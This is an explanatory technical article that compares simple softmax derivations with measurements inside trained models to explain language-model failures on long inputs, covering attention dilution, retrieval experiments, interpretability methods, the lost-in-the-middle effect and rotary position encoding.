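# Simple derivations and whole-model evidence in explaining why language models fail

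## What is a toy derivation, and what counts as evidence from a whole model?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Most current models use an architecture called the transformer, and they share some failures, such as overlooking clearly stated facts in a long document, miscounting the letters in a word, and stating falsehoods fluently. Many explanations of these failures are toy derivations, short calculations in which someone writes down a much simplified model, works out that it must fail, and concludes that full-sized models fail for the same reason. Whole-model evidence comes from measuring or altering the inside of a complete trained model while it does the thing that needs explaining. Toy derivations take little work and are easy to follow, and some have turned out to be right, but it is difficult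 to know which.

*Attention Dilution* (2026), a post on a personal blog, contains a typical toy derivation about models that miss the one relevant fact in a long input. When a transformer processes a token, it scores the earlier tokens for relevance and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. The post gives the relevant token a score 2.0 higher than the others, which all score the same. The relevant token then receives 45.1 per cent of the weight in an input of ten tokens and 6.9 per cent in an input of a hundred. According to the post, this kind of competition for weight is "exactly what happens in real LLMs" at 128,000 tokens and beyond.

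The arithmetic is correct, but the advantage of 2.0 is invented. With an advantage of 6.0, the relevant token would have kept 80 per cent of the weight among a hundred tokens. For the explanation to hold for a real model, the relevant token would have to score only about 2 higher than the others, which would have to score about equally, and that advantage would have to stay the same as the input grew. No other part of the network could be retrieving the same fact. The low weight would also have to cause the wrong answer, so that raising it would correct the answer. The post reports no measurements of any of this. It cites benchmark studies in which models get worse on long inputs, but any rival explanation would predict that too.

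People who build the models also give short architectural explanations of this kind. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for developers, attributes the same failure to a limited "attention budget" and to the n² pairwise relationships among n tokens. It also points out that training data contain more short sequences than long ones, a cause that no softmax calculation includes.

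### How a transformer turns tokens into a prediction

The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their output to the vector they read, so each position carries a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describe one layer by two additions, which in simplified notation are:

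after attention: h′ = h + Attn(h)

after the MLP: h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The vector after the last layer therefore equals the original token vector plus everything that every head and MLP has added. This sum lets researchers ask how much a single component contributed to a prediction.

An attention head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector at each position. The attention logit of an earlier token is the dot product of the current token's query with the earlier token's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each. The head converts these logits into weights, takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Because the head compares the query with each key separately, models need a positional encoding, which makes the logits depend on the tokens' positions.

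The function that converts logits into weights is softmax. For logits z₁ to zₙ, the weight of item i is

wᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

If three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the weights unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The relevant item's weight therefore depends on the logit gap, the difference between its logit and those of its competitors. Doubling the three logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top weight to 0.87. How sharply a head can single out one token among thousands depends on how large a gap training has produced, which can't be calculated from the formula alone.

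Softmax appears again at the end of the model. A final matrix turns the last residual-stream vector into one output logit for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into the probabilities from which the system draws the next token. A small attention weight on the right fact is different from a small probability of the right answer, though popular explanations often confuse the two, and most of the network may lie between them. After drawing a token, the system adds it to the input and runs the whole computation again. A model that produces intermediate text before its answer, called a chain of thought, therefore gets many more passes than one that answers directly, and it can copy a distant fact into its recent text before using it.

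### Four kinds of simplification

The blog posts *Attention Dilution* and *hallucination context filling* (2025) both rest on assumed numbers. The second models a language model's fabrications using N pieces of information that each push the output logits up or down. Its central assumption is that these influences scale as 1/N, by analogy with the averaging in attention. Derivations like these omit training, which adjusts a model's queries and keys to widen whichever gaps improve its predictions. They can show that a failure is possible and how small a gap would produce it, but we have to measure a given model to find out whether its gap is that small.

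A derivation can also keep the numbers general and simplify the architecture. In *Long Context, Less Focus* (2026), a query averages over n context tokens, of which a fixed number m matter. The central theorem shows that the share of attention on those m tokens falls as n grows, and a corollary shows that the model's prediction becomes less and less sensitive to them. The paper offers the result as a "unified theoretical explanation" of the failures in its experiments. A deployed model, though, has many heads in each of many layers, and the heads in later layers operate on vectors that earlier heads have already changed.

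That difference can make an impossible task easy. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives an example in a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. Suppose a text has mentioned "Neel Nanda" several times and has just reached "Neel" again. To predict "Nanda", a head has to find the token that followed "Neel" earlier, but a key computed from the token "Nanda" alone contains no information about the token before it. An earlier layer must first copy that information forward one position. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, can then use it to find the token that followed "Neel". A proof that one layer cannot do this would be correct but would not apply to a model with two layers.

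When researchers train a small model on a synthetic task, they don't have to guess the logits, because the model learns its own. Nanda took apart a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition, where sums wrap round like hours on a clock. The model represented the numbers as rotations of a circle and combined them with trigonometric identities, which Nanda had not expected. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites the case as one that researchers understood only in retrospect. So even for one layer and one task, an explanation derived without examining the trained model would probably have been wrong. A small trained model still lacks the size of a large model and the messiness of natural text. It learns a single task, whereas a large model fits many tasks into the same weights and may learn a different method for the same sum.

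An asymptotic proof, one about what happens as some quantity grows without limit, can cover a model of any depth without showing when a particular model will fail. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) contains a theorem about every attention head in an architecture made only of MLPs and softmax attention layers. It assumes a fixed vocabulary and a non-zero temperature, a setting that divides the logits before softmax. Each head's weights must then spread out "given sufficiently many tokens", even if they were sharp on inputs like those in training. This happens because the logits of such a model stay within a fixed range. If the gap between any two logits is at most G, no weight over n tokens can exceed e^G / (e^G + n − 1), which goes to zero as n grows. How many tokens are sufficient depends on G. If G were 15, the bound would still allow half the weight to fall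 on a single token at three million tokens. The theorem holds however the model was trained, so it doesn't give the length at which a particular model will fail.

Real derivations often combine these simplifications. The theorem in *Long Context, Less Focus* uses both a reduced architecture and a growing n, so the reader has to account for the omitted layers and for the gap between the limit and a finite n.

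### Evidence from inside a complete model

Barez and colleagues place the methods for studying models on a range from correlational to causal. A correlational finding shows that some internal quantity varies with the behaviour. To get a causal finding, the researcher changes the quantity and checks whether the behaviour changes too.

The most direct way to check a softmax explanation is to record the attention weights. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) records them by layer and head at each step of generation, and reports that the weight on the target and the model's accuracy both drop sharply as the input grows. These numbers are measured, unlike the invented ones in a toy derivation, but on their own they show only a correlation. An early layer might fail to mark the passage as relevant, causing both the low attention in later layers and the errors. The paper also tests a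 form of extra training at test time, which kept the attention weight higher and improved accuracy. This supports a causal reading, although such training may change other things besides attention.

Another weakness of attention weights is that they leave out the size of the vectors they multiply (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). A large weight on a tiny value vector has very little effect on the output.

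Ablation is an intervention in which the researcher replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and runs the model again. If the behaviour disappears, the model depended on that component for it, at least on those inputs. Using zeros can mislead, because later layers may never have received such a vector in training, and the unfamiliar input may itself cause the damage. Ferrando and colleagues also mention early experiments in which removing a significant fraction of a model's attention heads did little harm to its performance, which makes a derivation that depends entirely on one head harder to defend.

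Activation patching replaces an internal value with a meaningful one from another run. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the researcher runs the model on "Paris is in", saves the output of one MLP, and inserts it at the same place in a run on "Rome is in". The prediction changes from "Italy" to "France". The MLP output therefore carries information that can determine the answer, and the change in the difference between the two output logits measures the size of its effect. Researchers also patch values from a clean run into a corrupted one to find which are enough to restore the right answer. Both methods give causal evidence about the model's behavior on the prompts tested.

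A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. To probe for sentiment, for example, a researcher collects activations on positive and negative sentences, trains the classifier on them, and tests it on new sentences. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a readable form, but not that the model uses it, so the evidence is correlational. Probes can still help explain failures by distinguishing a model that never represented a fact from one that represented it but answered wrongly.

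Probing results depend heavily on which property the researcher looks for. Nanda's example is a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes failed to detect whether the piece on a square was black or white, so the original researchers had to use more complicated probes. Nanda then found that linear probes could detect whether the piece belonged to the player about to move.

With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a researcher can find properties without naming them in advance. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated concepts. An SAE is a second network that learns to represent the model's activations with a few active units, called features, from a very large set. The researcher then labels each feature with what it stands for, often based on the texts that activate it. This evidence is correlational until the researcher turns a feature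 up or down inside the model and the output changes as expected from the label, which makes the evidence causal.

A circuit is a set of such components and the connections between them that, on the researcher's account, carries out a given behaviour. Some researchers look for the smallest set of heads and MLPs that can reproduce a capability across a whole dataset. Others trace a single prompt. In circuit tracing, they replace the contents of the MLPs with interpretable features and draw an attribution graph, which records how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output logit. Because the graph is partly based on a stand-in for the model, its arrows are hypotheses about causes until someone ablates or patches the corresponding parts of the original. The graph is also narrow in scope. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods explain the choice of one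 specific token, and that behaviours spread over many tokens remain hard to trace.

### The case for toy models, and Nanda's complaint

A toy model gives the researcher more control than any of these methods, because the researcher chooses the data and can vary one factor at a time. If the network is small enough, the researcher can make exact statements about it and sometimes explain everything it computes. On a synthetic task, the researcher also knows the right answer in advance and can check the explanation against it. In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, Liu takes the idea from physics, where the Ising model considers only interactions between neighbouring atoms and still reproduces the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism.

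Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic found induction heads in a two-layer, attention-only model. A follow-up paper found them in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and Nanda later saw them in one with 70 billion. In the conversation with The Inside View, he calls this one of the best vindications so far of studying tiny models.

In the same interview, however, Nanda criticizes people who play with toy models and form "beautiful, elegant hypotheses about what happens in real models". Many of them came to AI safety through theoretical arguments, and their research proposals never include checking the language models they care about. Nanda calls this omission "a really crucial mistake". As someone who helped to find induction heads, Nanda is objecting to stopping at toy models rather than to using them.

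Liu reports a common criticism that a toy result may not carry over to a real model, or may carry over for entirely different reasons. The second possibility is the bigger problem for explanations of failure. If a derivation predicts that models will do badly on a task and they do, the derivation looks confirmed, even if several other causes would have produced the same score. Liu proposes moving from the toy to the real model one feature at a time to find where the behaviour changes. The process can start from either the toy or the real model. In one project on image generation, Liu suggested keeping the complex network and cutting the data down to ten images, one for each class in the dataset.

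Checking a derivation against a full model is also harder than the complaint implies. Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reports that the Google DeepMind team has turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, partly out of disappointment with its progress. Nanda writes that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models acting in complex environments with long chains of thought. A short calculation is also most tempting in these cases, because so little else is available. The team now ties each project to a proxy task with a measurable result, such as predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Researchers can use such tasks to test a toy derivation as readily as a circuit.

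## Does softmax arithmetic explain failures on long inputs?

Attention dilution is the fall in a relevant token's attention weight as more tokens share the same softmax. The standard toy derivation of failures on long inputs relies on this effect, and researchers have now found it in complete models. In a small document-search model, it accounts for much of a collapse in performance at around a million tokens. But dilution can't be the whole explanation, because other models lose accuracy on long inputs even when the irrelevant tokens are excluded from the softmax.

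### How large a gap a long input needs

Suppose one relevant token has an attention logit D higher than each of the other n − 1 tokens, which all score the same. Its weight is then

w = e^D / (e^D + n − 1)

If D is 5, e^D is about 148, and the token gets 0.13 of the weight at n = 1,000 but only 0.0015 at n = 100,000. If D is 12, e^D is about 163,000, and the token gets 0.99 of the weight at n = 1,000 and 0.62 at n = 100,000. As in the *Attention Dilution* post, the conclusion depends on the assumed gap.

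Solving for D gives the gap that a head needs to keep a given weight:

D = ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w))

To keep half its weight on one token, an attention head needs a score gap of 6.9 at 1,000 tokens, 11.5 at 100,000 and 13.8 at a million. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* proves the same logarithmic requirement for the worst case, in which every other token scores as close to the target as the gap allows. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) list this "softmax crowding" and the rarity of distant positions in training data among the reasons a model's usable context is shorter than its nominal one. But the required gap grows slowly, by only 6.9 from 1,000 tokens to a million, and a trained head may already have that much to spare.

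Competing tokens in real text don't all have the same score. According to another lemma in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, if m competitors score within Δ of the relevant token, its weight is at most 1 / (1 + m e^−Δ). A hundred competitors within 1 of the relevant token therefore keep its weight below 0.03, however short the input. A long input lowers the weight in this way only if it contains many tokens that match the head's query nearly as well as the relevant token does.

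### The dispersion theorem and its assumptions

The theorem in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* relies on a lemma that bounds attention weights from below and above. If δ is the largest logit minus the smallest and θ is the temperature, each of the n weights lies between e^(−δ/θ)/n and e^(δ/θ)/n. If δ stays fixed as n grows, all the weights therefore shrink in proportion to 1/n, which the paper calls dispersion.

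To apply the lemma to a transformer, the proof has to show that the logits stay within a bound that holds at every input length. A finite vocabulary has finitely many input vectors, so these are bounded. MLPs are continuous functions, so they map bounded regions to bounded regions. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, which can't lie outside the range of those vectors. The queries and keys in every layer therefore stay within limits that don't depend on n, and so do their dot products, the logits.

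The theorem also assumes global attention, in which a head's softmax covers the whole input. If a head attends only to the last few thousand tokens, or to a shortlist of fixed size, n stops growing with the input. Model builders can limit attention in this way. They can also break the assumption of bounded logits by multiplying the logits by something that grows with n.

The same paper reports that, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the average spread across heads was 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B, two open models from Google. D can't exceed the spread, because the spread is measured down to the lowest-scoring token. A head with a spread of 5.69 could therefore give any one token in that file at most 0.07 of the weight. But the widest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.78, and a head that kept that spread on an input of a million tokens could give one token 0.72 of the weight. Many heads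 do work that doesn't require singling out one token, so the average is a poor guide to the few that retrieve facts.

### Gaps on the heads that retrieve

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *THE FIRST DROP OF INK*, measured the gap on those few heads. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a question, one passage containing the answer, and enough other passages to fill a long context. They selected the 1 to 2 per cent of heads that scored the answer passage highest. On these heads, the average logit of the answer passage was about 7 to 10 higher than that of a repeated filler sentence ("The grass is green. The sky is blue…"), but only 2 to 3 higher than that of Wikipedia passages on the same subject that lacked the answer.

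These gaps fall on both sides of the toy derivation's dividing line. Suppose the answer passage has 125 tokens, and every token has its passage's average logit. The answer passage would get between 52 and 96 per cent of the weight against 128,000 tokens of filler, but between 0.7 and 1.9 per cent against 128,000 tokens of related passages. The calculation is rough because the highest-scoring tokens dominate a softmax, and averaging hides them. Still, the same model could have a large margin or almost none on the same question, depending on what else is in the context.

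Gao and colleagues used the formula to make a more specific prediction. The two gaps differ by 5.83 on average, so each token of a related passage adds about 340 times as much to the softmax denominator as a token of filler. The first few related passages should therefore cause most of the loss in accuracy. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset in a context of 128,000 tokens, the first tenth of related passages caused 58 per cent of the total loss, compared with the 10 per cent expected if the loss were evenly spread. Predicting the shape of a decline is a harder test than predicting a decline, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. If a model tends to take its answer from any plausible passage, a few wrong ones may be enough to mislead it, and adding more would make little difference.

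Gao and colleagues also tried widening the gaps directly by lowering the attention temperature to 0.9, which multiplies every gap by 1.11. This should favour the answer passage, but accuracy fell for every mixture of passages. They attribute the drop to the model having learned its weights at a temperature of 1. The temperature change also affects heads that have nothing to do with retrieval, so the experiment neither confirms dilution nor counts strongly against it.

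### A collapse at a million tokens

The most detailed measurements of dilution come from Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They trained BlockSearch, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, to read a collection of documents and a query and output the four-digit code of the document that answers the query, called the gold document. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on 500 to 10,000, with the largest collections close to a million tokens. Two design features make the results easier to interpret. Each document's tokens attend only to that document, while the query attends to all of them. Position numbers also restart with every document, so a larger collection does not put the gold document further from the query.

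The comparison system was a dense retriever built from the same base model. It turns the query and each document into separate vectors and returns the document whose vector matches best, so the documents never share an attention softmax. Gollapudi and colleagues also tested Gemini-3-flash, a commercial Google model, without training it for the task. The table gives recall on MS MARCO, a set of web search queries. Recall is the percentage of queries for which the top answer was correct. Gold weight is the gold document's median share of attention weight, over 100 queries, on six retrieval heads in layer 19. The last two columns are for a version of BlockSearch with a modified softmax.

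| Documents | Dense retriever, recall | Gemini-3-flash, recall | BlockSearch, recall | BlockSearch, gold weight | Modified softmax, recall | Modified softmax, gold weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 95.8 | 0.823 | 95.5 | 0.915 |
| 1,000 | 75.2 | 72.8 | 75.2 | 0.478 | 74.5 | 0.625 |
| 2,500 | 52.8 | 52.0 | 43.8 | 0.102 | 49.8 | 0.142 |
| 5,000 | 38.5 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 0.018 | 33.8 | 0.057 |
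| 10,000 | 20.2 | 16.2 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 16.5 | 0.019 |

Much of the decline has nothing to do with softmax. The full collection contains 24 decoys for each query, which are passages that another model rated as closely related, while the 500-document version contains fewer than one of them on average. The search therefore gets harder as the collection grows, and the dense retriever's recall falls to 20.2 per cent. Gemini-3-flash declines in almost the same way, so its result, the only one here from a recent commercial model, is not evidence of dilution. Dilution has to explain why BlockSearch falls so much further, to 0.2 per cent.

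Gollapudi and colleagues split the output of layer 19 in BlockSearch into the parts contributed by the gold document and by everything else. The gold document's share, meaning the length of its part divided by the length of the whole output vector, fell from 0.91 at 500 documents to 0.01 at 10,000, while the whole vector became only about 36 per cent shorter. The share from the text of other documents rose from 0.28 to 0.87. The shares don't add up to one because the parts point in different directions.

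A small attention weight on the relevant token does not necessarily make a model fail. The ratio of two tokens' weights is e raised to the difference between their logits, regardless of input length, and *Modelling Attention with Aitchison Geometry* shows that under idealised conditions such relative differences survive in long inputs. If the contributions of thousands of irrelevant tokens cancelled out, the relevant token's small contribution could still be detectable. In BlockSearch, they did not cancel out. The layer's outputs for different queries became nearly parallel, with median cosine similarity rising from 0.47 at 500 documents to 0.90 at 10,000, so most of the output was the same whatever the query.

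### How much of the collapse the formula predicts

The gold document's attention weight fell from 0.823 to 0.0018, which cut its odds against the rest of the collection by a factor of about 2,800. If all the logits had kept their typical values, twenty times as many documents would have cut the odds by a factor of 20 and left the gold document with a weight of about 0.19. The toy derivation therefore correctly predicts the direction of the change, but the size of the collection accounts for only 3.00 of the 7.94 drop in log-odds.

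The remaining 4.94 came from the gold document's logits falling relative to those of the others. Its highest logit dropped from 25.31 to 13.86. BlockSearch processes each document separately, so the gold document's keys hardly change when others join the collection, and the drop must come from the query vector. Earlier layers build that vector while attending to the whole collection, so dilution in those layers may have weakened it. The model may also have produced a poor query because it had never trained on more than 256 documents. A calculation with a single softmax and a fixed D leaves out both possibilities.

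Rankings provide another check, because softmax never changes the order of the logits, however thinly a head spreads its weight. At least one layer-19 head ranked the gold document first for 98 per cent of queries at 500 documents, but this fell to 51 per cent at 2,500, 33 per cent at 5,000 and 8 per cent at 10,000. So for most queries in the largest collection, every head in that layer had scored some wrong document at least as high as the gold document before softmax was applied. At 5,000 documents, the model answered 18.8 per cent of queries correctly. Dilution could account for the gap between 33 and 18.8 per cent, although the 33 per cent is generous because it counts a query if any of 16 heads is right, and the rest of the model has no means of identifying that head.

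### Attempts to repair the softmax

If dilution causes the errors, countering it should restore the answers. Gollapudi and colleagues tried three ways of doing this.

An additive sink is a learned constant in the softmax denominator that lets some of the weight go to no document. With 10,000 documents, it raised recall only from 0.2 to 2.5 per cent. The formula implies a weak effect, because the constant reduces every document's weight by the same factor, so the gold document's weight relative to the others stays the same.

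Log-length scaling, which produced the last two columns of the table, multiplies every logit by s ln n, where s is a learned number. A gap of D becomes sD ln n, and the relevant item's weight becomes roughly 1 / (1 + n^(1 − sD)). If sD is greater than 1, the weight no longer shrinks as n grows. The dispersion theorem doesn't apply, because the logits now have no fixed bound. With scaling, recall at 10,000 documents rose to 16.5 per cent, not far below the dense retriever's. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two documents, recall rose from 0.5 to 56.8 per cent. The gold document's weight still fell to 0.019, because scaling raises the logits of strong competitors too. Scaling also widens the lead of any wrong document that outscores the right one.

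The model answered only about one query in six correctly, and the gold weight on those queries may have been much higher than the median of 0.019. The median therefore doesn't show that a model can answer well with under 2 per cent of its attention on the right document. Recall and gold weight also move together across the two versions in the table. The original model at 5,000 documents has a gold weight of 0.018 and a recall of 18.8 per cent, while the scaled model at 10,000 has 0.019 and 16.5 per cent. Dilution would produce this pattern, but harder queries could also lower both numbers.

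The most direct test is routing, in which the model keeps the 256 documents that score highest at layer 16 and ignores the rest in later layers. With BlockSearch's original softmax, routing raised recall at 10,000 documents from 0.2 to 18.8 per cent, and on HotpotQA to 78.5 per cent, compared with 79.5 for the dense retriever. The model had already given the removed documents low scores, so their number had been harming recall. However, the model was also trained on 256 documents, so routing may have helped by giving the later layers an input of the same size as in training.

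These repairs do not solve the problem everywhere. LIMIT is a benchmark of short biographies with queries such as who likes Joshua trees. With 10,000 biographies, scaling alone scored 1.3 per cent and scaling with routing scored 13.5 per cent. The dense retriever scored 2.9 per cent, so letting documents share a softmax can still beat comparing each one with the query separately.

### Attention weight and accuracy in a general model

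*Let's (not) just put things in Context* gives figures for Qwen3-4B, which is a general model, unlike the specialised BlockSearch. In one task, the model had to find the single faulty transaction in a bank log. As the input grew from 512 to 9,560 tokens, the attention weight on the target fell from 0.46 to 0.04 and accuracy fell from 36 to 1 per cent. In the other task, the model had to find a bug in a code repository. As the input grew from 512 to 10,000 tokens, the weight fell from 0.64 to 0.12 and accuracy fell from 50 to 10 per cent. These weights are averages over all layers and heads, so they are not comparable with those from BlockSearch's six retrieval heads.

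The paper's extra training changes only the matrices that produce queries and leaves the keys and values unchanged, so it acts quite directly on attention logits. On the longest bank logs, it kept the target's weight at 0.25 and accuracy at 8.4 per cent. The paper also proves that such training widens the gap, but the proof assumes a training objective that rewards attention to the target. The actual training predicts the next token in random stretches of the input, which may not contain the target, so the measured weights are better evidence than the proof.

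The same figures show that attending to the right place is not enough to get the answer right. After the extra training, the target's weight stayed almost constant between logs of 512 and 2,536 tokens, at 0.42 and 0.41, but accuracy fell from 28.0 to 14.4 per cent. A longer log contains more sums to check, and a model that attends to the faulty line still has to do the arithmetic. In the code task, where the prompt describes the bug and the work is closer to pure search, accuracy fell only from 45.7 to 41.6 per cent over a similar range.

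### Losses with the competitors removed

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether a model can fail on a long input without any dilution. They split short problems into evidence and a question, put up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens between them, and masked those tokens so that they received no attention weight. The evidence then competed with exactly the same tokens as in the short version. Accuracy still fell on every task:

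| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no padding | Change at 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral-7B-v0.3, no padding | Change at 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed variables | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

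Dilution can't explain these losses, because n did not grow. The distance between the evidence and the question did grow, and models encode distance in the attention logits. Du and colleagues therefore ran another version with the evidence right beside the question and whitespace in front of both. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral at 30,000 tokens. But in that version the whitespace tokens were back in the softmax. Neither experiment removed both the competing tokens and the distance, so the title's claim about length "alone" goes a little further than the results support.

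Dilution is especially hard to reconcile with the programming task, where Llama lost 50.0 points with masked tokens but only 19.4 with visible whitespace. Under dilution, masking should never do more harm than whitespace, because it removes tokens that compete for attention. Part of the masked loss may instead come from the unusual input, since an empty stretch of 30,000 positions is probably unlike anything in training, a problem that also affects ablation with zeros.

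Both models are small and date from 2024, and larger models don't reliably show an effect of the same size. Du and colleagues could not mask tokens in commercial models, but they padded the problems with whitespace. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the variables perfectly at every length. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point at 30,000 tokens, Gemini lost 3.9, and a Claude model lost 67.6.

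Gao and colleagues found a similar effect without masking anything. In one experiment they started with about 26,000 tokens of related passages and 102,000 tokens of random ones, and removed only the random ones. If random passages score about as low as the filler sentence did, they add only about 1 per cent to the softmax denominator, and removing them should hardly change the answer passage's weight. Yet down to a length of 47,000 tokens, removing them helped almost as much as removing related passages did in a parallel experiment. Below that length, removing related passages helped more. Either shortening the input helped other than through the softmax denominator, or the gaps themselves depend on length, as they did in BlockSearch.

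### Facts a model locates but fails to use

Dilution can explain a wrong answer only if the model failed to retrieve the relevant text. Du and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to recite the evidence and question from multiple-choice problems padded with essays to 30,000 tokens. It recited them word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases, as often as with the short versions, but its accuracy in answering the problems fell by 24.2 per cent. However, the model recited and answered in separate runs, and an attention head may retrieve a passage more easily when the prompt asks for it than when the model is solving a problem.

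In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B either 100 random key-value pairs or 30 documents, and asked for the value of one key or the answer to one question. For each layer, they trained a probe to predict, from the last token's vector, which pair or document held the answer. With the key-value pairs, the best layer's probe was almost always right, even when the model gave a wrong value or denied that the key was there. With the documents, the best probe was also more accurate than the model's own answers, wherever the right document was placed. Lu and colleagues call this pattern "know but don't tell".

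The location could only have reached the last token through attention, so some head must have attended to the relevant part of the input. This rules out the simplest version of dilution, in which no information gets through. But the information may still be too faint for the rest of the network to use, even if a probe trained to detect it succeeds. The probe's task is also easier than the model's, since the probe has to identify one of 100 positions while the model has to copy a long random string. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that identifying a location and quoting from it are different abilities.

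Du and colleagues propose a remedy that does not require knowing which cause is at work. The model copies out the relevant evidence, then answers from a new, short prompt that contains only the copied text and the question. On mathematics problems padded to 26,250 tokens, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. The short prompt removes both the competing tokens and the distance, so the improvement fits either explanation. The method depends on the model copying the right passage, and Du and colleagues note that it made open models worse on a benchmark where they often failed to do so.

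## Why do models miss facts in the middle of a long input?

A model may use a fact at the start or end of a long input but miss the same fact in the middle. Attention dilution can't explain the difference, because moving a passage doesn't change how many tokens compete with it for the final token's attention. A popular explanation, that the way models encode position makes attention fade with distance, rests on a toy derivation with unrealistic vectors. A derivation from two other parts of the architecture fits trained models much better, but it predicts how strongly each token influences the output, not whether the model answers correctly. Training data also affect how much position matters and can remove most of the effect.

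### The U-shaped curve

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models 2,655 questions people had asked Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Only one passage contained the answer, and the rest were related passages without it. Liu and colleagues varied the position of the answer passage. Accuracy was highest when that passage came first or last and lowest when it came in the middle, so a plot of accuracy against position forms a U.

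OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 88.3 per cent when it received only the passage containing the answer and 56.1 per cent when it received no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer at the worst position, it scored lower than it did with no passages. Even among models of that time, the curve was not universal. On a task that required looking up one random string among up to 300, Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every position, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct again did worst in the middle.

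A small experiment in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) separates the effect of the answer passage's position from that of the number of documents. With the passage fixed at the start, increasing the number of documents from 10 to 30 hardly changed one model's accuracy. Moving the passage to different positions among 20 documents changed its accuracy more.

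### Does rotary position encoding make attention fade?

Many current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE). It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at its own speed. In the standard version, the fastest turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. Apart from a constant scale, the attention logit between two tokens at distance r is then

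logit(r) = Σₖ aₖ cos(r gₖ − φₖ)

where gₖ is the speed of pair k, aₖ is the length of the query's arrow times the length of the key's arrow, and φₖ is the angle between the two arrows before rotation.

The inventors of RoPE argued that it lowers attention to distant tokens. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go!*, point out that most such arguments assume constant queries and keys, for example vectors whose entries are all ones. The decay follows from this assumption. Each arrow in the query then points the same way as its partner in the key, so every φₖ is zero. At distance zero all the cosines equal one, and the logit is at its maximum. As the distance grows, the arrows rotate out of alignment, the cosines partly cancel, and the logit drops.

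Training can produce other angles. If φₖ equals 50gₖ for every pair, all the cosines equal one at a distance of 50 tokens, and the logit peaks there instead. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any distance, some key puts the peak at that distance. They also prove that if the entries of queries and keys are independent Gaussian random numbers, the expected logit is zero at every distance, so it does not decay as distance grows.

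Random vectors are no more realistic than all-ones vectors, so Barbero and colleagues also measured the average length of the arrows at each speed in Gemma 7B. This length limits how much a speed can contribute to a logit. The slowest pairs had the longest arrows, and Barbero and colleagues suspect that these carry content, since a slow arrow barely turns from one token to the next. The fast pairs mattered mostly in a few heads, especially in the first and last layers. One of these heads attends to the previous token whatever the word is, and another attends to the current token. These positional heads are easy to see in the attention patterns, but the claim about content is less certain because the length of an arrow doesn't show what information it carries.

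Even if attention did fade steadily with distance, accuracy would be worst at the start of the input, not in the middle. MPT-30B-Instruct has a built-in decay because it uses ALiBi instead of RoPE, and ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from every attention logit. Yet the model retrieved strings from the start better than from the middle.

RoPE may still cause errors on long inputs by making logits swing up and down with distance. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, analyse query and key vectors from trained models and find that the fast pairs cause these swings, which are sometimes large enough to reverse which of two tokens scores higher. The slow pairs hardly distinguish neighbouring positions. Rescaling the fast pairs raised accuracy by at most 20 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 25 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The swings could hurt retrieval at any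 distance, so they don't explain why retrieval is worst in the middle.

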